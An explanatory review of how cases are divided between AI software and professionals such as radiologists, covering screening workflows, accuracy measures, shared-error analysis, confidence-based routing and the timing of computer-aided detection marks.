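# Workflow designs for dividing cases between AI systems and professionals

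## The arrangements and the measures used to compare them

Software can judge many of the cases that once needed a trained person, such as chest X-rays, life insurance applications and bank fraud alerts. An organisation that buys such software needs an arrangement, meaning a fixed rule for which cases the AI handles alone and which go to the professional who would otherwise decide them, such as a radiologist, underwriter, fraud analyst or lawyer. For cases that both look at, the arrangement also sets who looks first, whether either sees the other's opinion beforehand, and whose decision stands.

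One AI product can be used in many arrangements, with different results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) ran a single product in a Scottish screening service and modelled 17 ways of using it. These differed in how many cancers they found, how many women they called back and how many readings they saved. Most of the measured evidence on such choices comes from breast screening, and a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is the easiest case to follow.

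### How a case travels

Without AI, a radiologist reads the mammogram and either calls it normal or recalls the woman for more tests. In some American programmes that one opinion is final. Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge the scan independently and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles the hard cases (arbitration). Programmes differ on which cases go to arbitration. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that in most of Europe a scan usually goes to consensus when the readers disagree or when both flag it. In the standard arrangement in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, only disagreements go to a third reader.

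The mildest way to add AI is to have it mark suspicious spots on the image. In second-reader mode, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, forms an opinion, then switches on the marks and looks again. In concurrent mode, the marks are visible from the start. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists this timing among the factors that may affect clinical performance. In both modes, the radiologist decides. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed thirteen studies covering about a million examinations. In the two that used concurrent marks, the radiologist did not have to do anything in response to a score.

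When the AI is one of two independent readers, it and a radiologist judge the scan separately. If they agree, the case usually ends there, after one human reading instead of two. If they disagree, the scan goes to another radiologist or a consensus meeting. Sossavi and colleagues found this to be the most common configuration. They also describe a rule without arbitration, under which the woman is recalled if either the AI or the radiologist flags her scan. de Vries and colleagues tested more cautious versions. In one, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that the scan is normal, and a second radiologist reads every other scan as before. In another, two radiologists complete their readings and any arbitration before the AI's result is used. If they decide not to recall the woman but the AI flags her scan, it gets one more human reading, so this version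 can add readings but not remove any.

In AI-first triage, the AI scores every case before anyone reads it, and the score determines how much reading the case gets or how soon. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every scan. Scans scored 1 to 7 went to one radiologist without the AI's marks, scans scored 8 or 9 went to one radiologist with the marks, and scans scored 10 went to two radiologists with the marks. Elsewhere in radiology, the score changes only the order of the queue, so a suspected bleed in the brain is read first and a bleed that the AI misses waits longer.

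Under autonomous clearing, the AI declares some scans normal and no professional looks at them. In one Swedish simulation in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI cleared every examination with a score of 3 or less and left the rest to two radiologists. The researchers chose this limit in advance to remove about half of all examinations.

In confidence-based deferral, the AI clears cases it confidently rates normal, recalls those it confidently rates abnormal, and refers the rest to professionals, who should do better on them. A Danish simulation used only the AI's suspicion score. The AI cleared scans that scored below 5 and recalled women whose scans scored above 9.989, and two radiologists read the rest. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes a Dutch team's version, which adds a separate estimate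 of the AI's uncertainty. Insurers and banks use a similar design called straight-through processing, in which software decides some applications, claims or alerts from start to finish and refers the rest to people.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the professional sees of the AI's output | Whose decision stands | What the AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | Professional | Nothing | Professional's, or the arbitrator's under double reading | Nothing |
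| Second-reader mode | Professional | Marks, after an unaided look | Professional's | Nothing |
| Concurrent mode | Professional, with the AI's marks in view | Marks, from the start | Professional's | Nothing |
| AI as one of two independent readers | Both, separately | Nothing before giving an opinion | The shared verdict; the arbitrator's if they disagree | Nothing, or a recall if one flag is enough |
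| AI-first triage | AI | Depends on the design: sometimes marks, sometimes only a place in the queue | Professional's | How many people read the case, or how soon |
| Autonomous clearing | AI | Receives only the cases that the AI did not clear | AI's on cleared cases, professional's on the rest | That a case is normal |
| Confidence-based deferral | AI | Receives only the uncertain cases | AI's at both ends, professional's in the middle | That a case is normal, or that it needs a recall |

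Real schemes combine these arrangements. MASAI combined triage with concurrent marks, and the main workflow that de Vries and colleagues tested paired an AI second vote on normal scans with the extra look after double reading. AI can reduce the number of human readings only where its output replaces one, so second-reader and concurrent marks can at best make each reading quicker or better.

The FDA also distinguishes among software that marks parts of an image, software that gives a likelihood of disease or a diagnosis, and "computer-triage" devices, which reduce or eliminate some part of the care a clinician now provides.

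### What the measures count

Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 6 have cancer. This share, the prevalence, is 0.6%, close to the 0.5% that Sossavi and colleagues take as typical of European programmes that screen every two years. A reader recalls 30 of the women, 5 with cancer and 25 without. The usual measures then have the following values.

- Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, is 5 of 6, or 83%.
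- Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader leaves alone, is 969 of 994, or 97.5%.
- The recall rate is 30 of 1,000, or 3%.
- The cancer detection rate is 5 per 1,000 women screened.
- Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 5 of 30, or 17%.
- Negative predictive value, the share of women called normal who really are free of cancer, is 969 of 970, or 99.9%.

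The last figure, the negative predictive value, is high even for a useless reader, because only 6 of the 1,000 women have cancer. A rule that calls every woman normal finds no cancers, so its sensitivity is zero, but its negative predictive value is 994 of 1,000, or 99.4%. A reader who finds only 3 of the 6 cancers, with the same 25 false alarms, reaches 99.7%. A perfect reader would score only 0.6 percentage points higher than the rule. Clearing half of the women by coin toss also gives 99.4% (497 of 500), since on average 3 cancers end up among the 500 cleared. Anyone assessing an AI that clears scans should therefore ask what share of all the cancers ended up in the cleared group, which for the coin toss is half.

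Both predictive values change with prevalence, even when the AI stays the same. If 300 of 1,000 patients had the disease, as they might on an emergency ward, a reader with the sensitivity and specificity above would have a positive predictive value of about 93%, up from 17%, and a negative predictive value of about 93%, down from 99.9%. Nina Kottler, a radiologist interviewed in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), concludes that AI is more reliable for ruling out disease where disease is rare. A patient there with a negative result is indeed very unlikely to have the disease, but that patient was already unlikely to have it before the AI was used. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that high negative predictive values coexist with reduced sensitivity for subtle abnormalities, and advises against using a negative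 AI result on its own to exclude significant disease.

This arithmetic requires knowing about the sixth woman, but nobody knows about her on the day of the screen, because women with normal screens get no further tests. Her cancer is found later, often as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next is due. Because the British programme invites women every three years, de Vries and colleagues, who studied women screened in 2023, could not yet state the true sensitivity of either the radiologists or the AI. Studies that report early must rely on the detection rate. A higher detection rate is good news, but a fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence that the extra detections matter.

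Detection and recall rates also depend heavily on who attends and how a programme works. In the thirteen studies reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues, detection under ordinary reading without AI ranged from 3.7 to 29.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and recall rates ranged from 2% to 13%. Comparing an AI arrangement in one country with ordinary reading in another is therefore close to meaningless, so the review uses ratios within each study. Study size also matters, because at a prevalence of 0.5%, 10,000 examinations contain about 50 cancers, and the margin of error around the detection rate is roughly 1.4 per 1,000 in either direction. A study of that size could not reliably detect a gain or loss of one cancer per 1,000 unless it put the same scans through both arrangements.

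Most studies measure workload by counting human readings, and the count depends on the number of arbitrators. The main workflow of de Vries and colleagues would save 31% of readings with one arbitrator, 25% with two and 19% with three. Readings also vary in length. In the same study, 63% of the additional reviews took half a minute or less, while a routine reading took 59 seconds on average. Hours are therefore a better measure for deciding how many radiologists to employ.

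Most of these arrangements use a risk score, which the AI gives each case, and a cut-off, the score at which the case changes route. Lowering the cut-off for suspicion catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. The product in the Scottish study came with four cut-off settings, from highest specificity to highest sensitivity. The same setting can flag different shares of scans at different times. At one setting, the AI flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, and the researchers could not tell whether chance or an update to the mammography machines caused the difference.

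A score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among 1,000 scans that the AI rates at 2%, for example, about 20 should show cancer. Many scores only rank cases. A scale from 1 to 10 can sort scans without showing how likely cancer is at a 7, and that is enough for reordering a queue. An arrangement that lets the AI act on its own confidence needs more than a ranking, and even a well-calibrated AI will sometimes be confidently wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman whose two radiologists disagreed. She was recalled after arbitration and had ductal carcinoma in situ, a pre-invasive cancer. Under the Dutch deferral rule, the AI's output would have counted as certain and she would not have been recalled.

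### The proposal to separate roles

In July 2025 the journal *Radiology* published an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. They argue against the usual practice of having a radiologist and an AI judge the same image together. Radiologists who do so sometimes accept wrong AI output (automation bias) and sometimes discount correct output (automation neglect). *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), from the journal's publisher, RSNA, quotes Rajpurkar: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." Rajpurkar and Topol propose giving the radiologist and the AI separate parts of the work, using one of three models.

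1. In the AI-first sequential model, the AI does the opening part of the job, such as gathering the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
2. In the doctor-first sequential model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI does complementary work such as writing the report and suggesting follow-up.
3. In the case allocation model, some cases go entirely to the AI, others to a radiologist, and the rest to a combination of the two.

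The two men favour case allocation, according to Carey in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, and its three pathways fit the table above fairly well. Ruling out normal cases is autonomous clearing, risk-based reader allocation is AI-first triage, and allocation by complexity is closest to deferral. The sequential models fit less well because they divide tasks within a case. The doctor-first model differs from second-reader mode because its AI drafts a report, whereas second-reader software checks the image. The editorial's categories are also loose. The publisher's example of AI-first work is a trauma centre where the AI reviews chest X-rays overnight, which goes well beyond preparing a history. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that the two men expect the boundaries to "often blur".

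The editorial says that a division of labour "might provide more reliable results", but acknowledges that little has been tested. Topol told RSNA that "It's still early for getting a definitive assessment". The editorial calls for pilots in real clinics that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and says that AI preparation of cases needs substantial improvement before wide use. Two months earlier, Rajpurkar had told Orenstein that the evidence on radiologists' biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions at once "might completely change this equation". Rajpurkar co-founded a company that builds such systems, so he has a stake in that possibility.

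Disappointing results from shared reading are evidence against shared reading, but only trials of separate roles can show that separate roles work better. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, concludes from studies in which AI alone beat AI plus experts that clinicians need better training in using AI. Case allocation also keeps a group of cases that both the AI and clinicians handle, and the old biases can return there. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises Rajpurkar's later proposal for shrinking that group. The AI reads the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's help only when they are unsure. This requires the AI's confidence to track its accuracy and clinicians to recognise when a case is beyond their ability.

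## Checking whether the AI and the professional make different mistakes

Dividing cases between an AI and a professional can reduce errors only if each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong. Their separate accuracy figures cannot show this. If an AI is right on 90% of cases and a radiologist on 85%, they might make entirely different mistakes, or the radiologist might make every mistake the AI makes, plus some more. If the radiologist does repeat all the AI's mistakes, handing cases from the AI to the radiologist can only add errors.

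### Counting shared errors

Suppose the AI and the professional judge the same 1,000 cases without seeing each other's answers, and someone knows the correct answers. The AI errs on 100 cases (10%), the professional on 150 (15%), and both on 40 (4%). The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Professional right | Professional wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 790 | 110 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 |

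A perfect router would send each case to whichever party will get it right, so it would fail only on the 40 cases that both get wrong. Its error rate would be 4%, compared with 10% for the AI alone. If the two parties' mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 15 errors, so an overlap of 40 suggests that some cases are hard for everyone. If they shared all 100 of the AI's errors, even a perfect router would do no better than the AI alone.

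A real router has to choose before anyone knows who is right, usually with little more to go on than the AI's score. If the AI handles every case, there are 100 errors. Moving one of the 60 cases in the bottom left of the table to the professional removes an error, and moving one of the 110 in the top right adds one. Moving any other case changes only the professional's workload. A router that sends 200 cases to the professional at random will include about 12 of the 60 and 22 of the 110, which raises the total to 110 errors. A router whose 200 cases include 40 of the 60 and only 15 of the 110 lowers the total to 75, a useful gain but less than half of what the perfect router would achieve. A router that relies on the AI's confidence will miss any errors the AI makes with high confidence. Software can also use past cases to learn where the professional tends to do better, but it needs the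 same paired answers.

An organisation can collect those answers by running the AI on old cases that professionals read unaided, or in a silent trial, where the AI judges live cases and nobody sees its output. In screening, the organisation should draw up separate tables for people with and without the disease. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, nearly all errors in a pooled table are false alarms, so a large overlap in missed cancers would barely show. The sample also has to be bigger than many pilots allow. Twelve shared errors in 300 cases give an estimate of 4%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

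### When a person does the routing

Most experiments leave the routing to a person, who sees the AI's answer and decides whether to follow it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

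The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the pooled experiments shows both results with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had always accepted its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Whatever the reason, the pattern gives organizations reason to doubt that showing a very accurate AI's answers to less accurate staff will produce better results than the AI alone.

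Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their pooled result was a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but the margin of error, from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, is so wide that the result is almost uninformative. These experiments also divided steps within a task, while most of the arrangements discussed here divide whole cases.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, the human-AI combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Experiments with some division of labour had better results, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory because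 those experiments may differ from the others in further ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

The pooled experiments don't show why people route cases badly, and many used students or online workers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. One of the four researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, also co-wrote the editorial that calls for separate roles.

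The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. With each X-ray, they saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to clinical histories. For each possible finding, the radiologist estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

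Some radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. Others read the same patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings. A third group read each case without the AI and then again with it. This last design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look, but the results were similar across all three designs.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of the cases. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and an unaided radiologist's judgement scored 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Part of that information was clinical history, and seeing it brought their estimates 4% closer to the correct answer. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's and made them take about 4% longer, but it did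 not improve their accuracy on average.

Seeing the AI's predictions had two opposite effects on radiologists' accuracy, which cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The second effect is odd because a person who combines evidence correctly can always disregard an uncertain prediction.

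Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two errors. The first is underweighting evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, while correct reasoning would give both a weight of 1. Underweighting wastes good advice, but it cannot make anyone worse off than having no advice, because any change of mind is still in the right direction.

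Harm arises when a physician treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though both have read the same image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two flags, it is 83% if their errors are independent. If we change the example so that the physician also flags half of the healthy people whom the AI flags, because the same harmless shadow misleads both, the chance after two flags is only about 9%. A physician who still reads two flags as 83% will treat many healthy people.

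The radiologists made a milder version of this mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimate, although correct reasoning would have lowered it. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would point a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

These results can miscount shared errors because the "correct" answer was the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, used because most of these findings have no definitive test. If a participant made the same mistake as the panel, the answer was marked correct, and an AI that avoided the mistake was marked wrong. The main results held under several other ways of setting the standard, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and a better AI would change how often each party is right, though it would not by itself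 lead radiologists to discount evidence they share with the AI.

### Who should read which X-ray, at what cost

If showing professionals the AI's prediction does not help, the prediction can instead be used to decide who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options at each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They then calculated which option had the lowest total cost, counting both mistakes and the radiologist's time. They counted a radiologist as costing $10 per patient, the AI as free, and a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own decisions. They had no dollar figure for a missed finding, so they repeated the calculation over a wide range of values.

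The division of cases depends on that cost. If a missed finding costs $100, paying a radiologist $10 to read a case is worthwhile only where it prevents the equivalent of one missed finding in every 10 cases. If a missed finding costs $10,000, preventing one in every 1,000 cases is enough. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case when a missed finding costs less than $100. As the cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, up to 51%. The AI is at least as accurate on the other 49%, so a radiologist would add expense without benefit. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, this division results in fewer costly mistakes and saves $4.90 per patient.

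Most of the 51% go to radiologists who do not see the AI's prediction. Assistance helped most where the AI was confident that the finding was absent, but the AI alone did even better in those cases. Where the AI was unsure, its prediction tended to mislead radiologists. An assisted radiologist was therefore the best choice in few cases. Assistance would have been worthwhile far more often if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, so better training could make it useful in more cases.

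The saving would probably be smaller in a working hospital. The calculation covers one finding at a time, and an X-ray that the AI can safely decide for airspace opacity may still need a radiologist to check for other findings. The researchers also worked out the division from existing readings and did not try it in practice. Radiologists may read differently when they know that they receive only the doubtful cases.

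### Predicting how a division will perform

Running an experiment for every possible division would take too long. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes measuring one curve and calculating the rest from it. The test case is fact-checking, where the AI and a person judge whether a statement is true.

1. Calibrate the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and call it x.
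2. Show x to people as they judge the statements, and record how often they are right at each value of x. This share is V(x).
3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. At x = 0.8 it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. At x = 0.2 it answers "false" and is also right 80% of the time. In general, its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x, written max(x, 1 − x).
4. Automate wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), because there people who have seen the AI's opinion still do worse than the AI. Give the remaining cases to people.
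5. Count how many cases fall at each value of x, and average the accuracies to predict the result of the whole arrangement.

The curve also indicates how much of the AI's prediction to reveal. If it is U-shaped, as it was here, people do best when they see the exact probability. If it bends the other way in places, because people stop making an effort when the AI is highly confident, a less precise signal can work better.

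The subjects were recruited and paid through Prolific, an online research panel, and were members of the American public rather than professional fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements taken from Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true and could search the web. When that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest.

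A second stage tested five policies on new participants. The predictions in the table come from the first stage. The figure for showing everyone the exact probability is the accuracy observed in the first stage, not a prediction.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest and see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
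| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best policy beat the AI alone, which scored 73.3%, and nearly all of the gain came from the routing. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A statistical model that combined the AI's probabilities with the participants' estimates reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining the two could have added little.

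When a person had to decide every case, the AI's opinion added about 3.5 points, and the traffic light worked as well as the exact number. Assistance therefore helped the fact-checkers more than it helped the radiologists. The fact-checkers also made different mistakes from the radiologists. They mostly trusted their own judgement too much, but gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved. A hospital or insurer could follow the same steps, but it would have to measure V(x) on its own staff, because the limits of 33% and 69% are specific to these participants and this task.

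The largest prediction error in the table is for people who worked without the AI's help. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. These people saw only the overall share of true statements, 65%, so the method predicted that they would do as well as people who saw an AI estimate of 65%. They did better, probably because many of the statements on which the AI was confident were also easy for people. The error was small because the AI's and the participants' judgements were only weakly related. It could be larger in radiology, where the AI and the radiologist look at the same image.

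### How the division changes as AI improves

Because V(x) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could reuse it with a different AI. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search switched on. Alone, it judged 86.4% of them correctly. The best division would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. That is two or three extra correct answers per 100 statements people check, which may not be worth their wages. Having people judge every statement with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

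No one in the experiment worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, so these figures depend on people responding to its 60% as they did to GPT-4o's. They may not do as well, since statements that are still hard for a much stronger model could be harder for people too. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's supposed errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key. As an AI gets better, a growing share of its apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the reference answers, so a table of shared errors will need a more careful key.

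Amin and colleagues study the same question with a mathematical model in which the professional and the AI draw on a common stock of clues. They define overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the professional already has. If the AI uses 100 clues and the professional knows 80 of them, the overlap is 0.8. The professional in the model always counts shared clues twice, so the benefit of showing the AI's opinion is the value of the new clues minus the harm from this double-counting. The best choice depends on the overlap as follows.

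- With low overlap, an assisted professional does best at first, and the AI alone does best once it is good enough.
- With medium overlap, a weak AI makes the professional worse, so the professional should work alone. A stronger AI is worth showing, and a stronger one still should decide alone.
- With high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, and the decision should pass directly from the professional alone to the AI alone.

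The AI is eventually the better choice in all three situations, but only because the model holds the professional's habits fixed while the AI improves. The model also assigns one mode to all cases of a kind, so it cannot show the benefit of handling easy and hard cases differently. It is mainly useful for identifying what to look for. Overlap is high when the AI and the professional read the same X-ray, but a professional who examines the patient or knows the customer has clues that the AI lacks.

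In the model, overlap stays roughly constant as the AI gets better at using the same kind of data, but it can change when the AI gains access to a new kind. For example, if a hospital replaces software that reads only X-rays with software that also reads patient records, the new software has some information that only the radiologists had before. The hospital should then count the shared errors again before keeping the old division of cases.

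## Choosing whether detection software shows its marks during or after the first look

An organisation that leaves every case with a professional can still use software to mark suspicious spots on the image. It must then decide whether the radiologist sees the marks from the start (concurrent mode) or only after an unaided look (second-reader mode). Researchers have compared the two modes mainly on CT colonography, in which radiologists search the bowel for polyps (growths that can turn into cancer), and on lung CT, in which they search for nodules. Much of this work is more than ten years old and covers an earlier generation of software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD). Second-reader mode takes longer in these studies, but whether it finds more disease is much less certain.

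### How a reading runs in each mode

In second-reader mode, the radiologist searches the whole bowel unaided, then checks each of the software's marks and settles the final list of polyps, which can include some the first search missed. The radiologist could also delete a polyp because the software left it unmarked, but that is risky when the software misses a lot. The largest comparison of the two modes in colonography, *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011), used software that found polyps in only 40 of the 56 patients who had them, according to AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*. The software also put an average of 13.6 false marks on each patient's scans, which the radiologist had to check.

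In concurrent mode, the radiologist checks the marks and searches the rest of the bowel in a single pass, then writes one list, so there is no record of what the radiologist would have found unaided.

A second-reader reading takes as long as an unaided one, plus the time to check the marks. It can save time only if the radiologist hurries the unaided search, which defeats its purpose. A concurrent reading can be shorter or longer than an unaided one, depending on whether the marks replace some of the searching or add to it. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) observed both effects in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*. With concurrent marks, the average reading time fell from 11.2 to 8.9 minutes for radiologists new to colonography but rose from 7.9 to 8.7 minutes for experienced ones. The researchers suspect the newcomers paid less attention to parts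 of the bowel without marks.

### What the direct comparisons found

In the 2011 comparison, Steve Halligan and colleagues at University College London had 16 experienced radiologists read the scans of 112 patients three times: unaided, in second-reader mode and in concurrent mode. The order was random, with at least a month between readings. Second-reader marks raised sensitivity for patients with polyps by 7.0 percentage points (margin of error 4.0 to 9.8), and concurrent marks raised it by 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.2). Specificity fell by 2.5 points in second-reader mode and 2.2 points in concurrent mode. The study measured each gain against unaided reading, and the margins of error overlap widely, so it is good evidence that second-reader marks help but weaker evidence that they help more than concurrent marks do.

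Boone and colleagues reanalysed 102 of these patients and added the ten newcomers, who had used only concurrent mode. They put missed polyps and false alarms on one scale using the following formula.

Net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1 / W) × (1 − p) / p

Here W is the number of false alarms that people would accept to find one more patient with polyps. A survey of patients and health professionals put it at 6. The share of screened people who have polyps, p, is 25%, so a change of one percentage point in specificity counts half as much as the same change in sensitivity. For the experienced radiologists, concurrent marks raised sensitivity by 4.6 points and lowered specificity by 2.7, a net benefit of about 3. Second-reader marks raised sensitivity by 6.9 points and lowered specificity by 2.0, a net benefit of about 6.

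The newcomers gained far more from concurrent marks, about 11. Boone and colleagues expect that second-reader marks would have helped them at least as much, but did not test this. Even with the marks, the newcomers found only 53% of patients with polyps, fewer than the 58% that experienced radiologists found without help, so the software did not make up for a lack of training. Medicsight, which supplied the software, ran both trials behind these figures.

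Smaller comparisons are less favourable to second-reader mode. In *CT colonography*, by Taylor, Charman and colleagues (2008), ten radiologists read 25 scans in both modes. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD boosts polyp detection on CTC for intermediate readers too* (2014) describes a study led by Thomas Mang in Vienna, with seven moderately experienced radiologists and 70 scans. For lung nodules, AuntMinnie reports one comparison of accuracy in both modes, and its *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports another that timed the readings. In the table, an accuracy score of 0.5 again means guessing.

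| Scans and readers | Measure | Unaided | Second-reader | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, 25 patients, 10 radiologists | Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Colon, 70 patients, 7 radiologists | Accuracy score | 0.781 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Lungs, nodules up to 30 mm | Accuracy score | 0.76 | 0.811 | 0.809 |
| Lungs, nodules up to 30 mm | False alarms per case | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Lungs, timed readings | Seconds per scan | 135 | 330 | 195 |

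The accuracy scores are almost the same in both modes, but radiologists seem to have reported more findings, both correct and incorrect, in second-reader mode. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, they found somewhat more polyps in that mode, especially small ones, although the difference could be due to chance. In Mang's study, they raised 0.40 false alarms per patient in second-reader mode and 0.26 in concurrent mode. Mang suggests that radiologists have second thoughts when they go over the same scan twice. The order of the readings may also have favoured concurrent mode in his study, because the radiologists always used it last, at least four weeks after reading the same scans in the other two ways.

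The difference in time is more consistent. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a concurrent reading took 2.9 minutes less than a second-reader one. In Mang's study, second-reader marks added two to six minutes and concurrent marks added no time. In the timed lung comparison, second-reader mode more than doubled the unaided reading time. Concurrent marks produced no significant gain in sensitivity, but different radiologists appear to have used the two modes, which may account for some of the difference. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010) describes a group at Kobe University that reached the opposite conclusion about lung scans, finding that its radiologists were much faster in concurrent mode and about as accurate. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, calls the evidence on lung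 nodules limited and varying, and notes several studies in which concurrent reading was quicker and only minimally less accurate.

Showing marks during the first look can both improve detection and save time if the marks are good. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists in a British lung screening trial either read scans alone or started from nodules that a radiographer, rather than software, had already identified. With the radiographers' help, sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% and reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, but false alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Newer lung software may offer similar benefits. AuntMinnie's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes a study of 340 scans in which AI help raised sensitivity from 59% to 73%, left specificity almost unchanged and cut reading time from 133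 to 116 seconds. That study compared AI help only with unaided reading.

### How marks change the search

A mark draws the eye to one place, and the radiologist may then search the rest of the image less. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* adds that marks can affect the judgement that follows the search. In one of its experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place.

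Eye tracking confirms that marks change where radiologists look, but not always in the same way. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they looked closely at 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and spent a second longer on the area of the cancer. Their accuracy score rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so on these images the narrower search did no overall harm. However, half of the women had cancer, and according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe's editorial on the study called for a test on ordinary screening cases, where cancer is rare.

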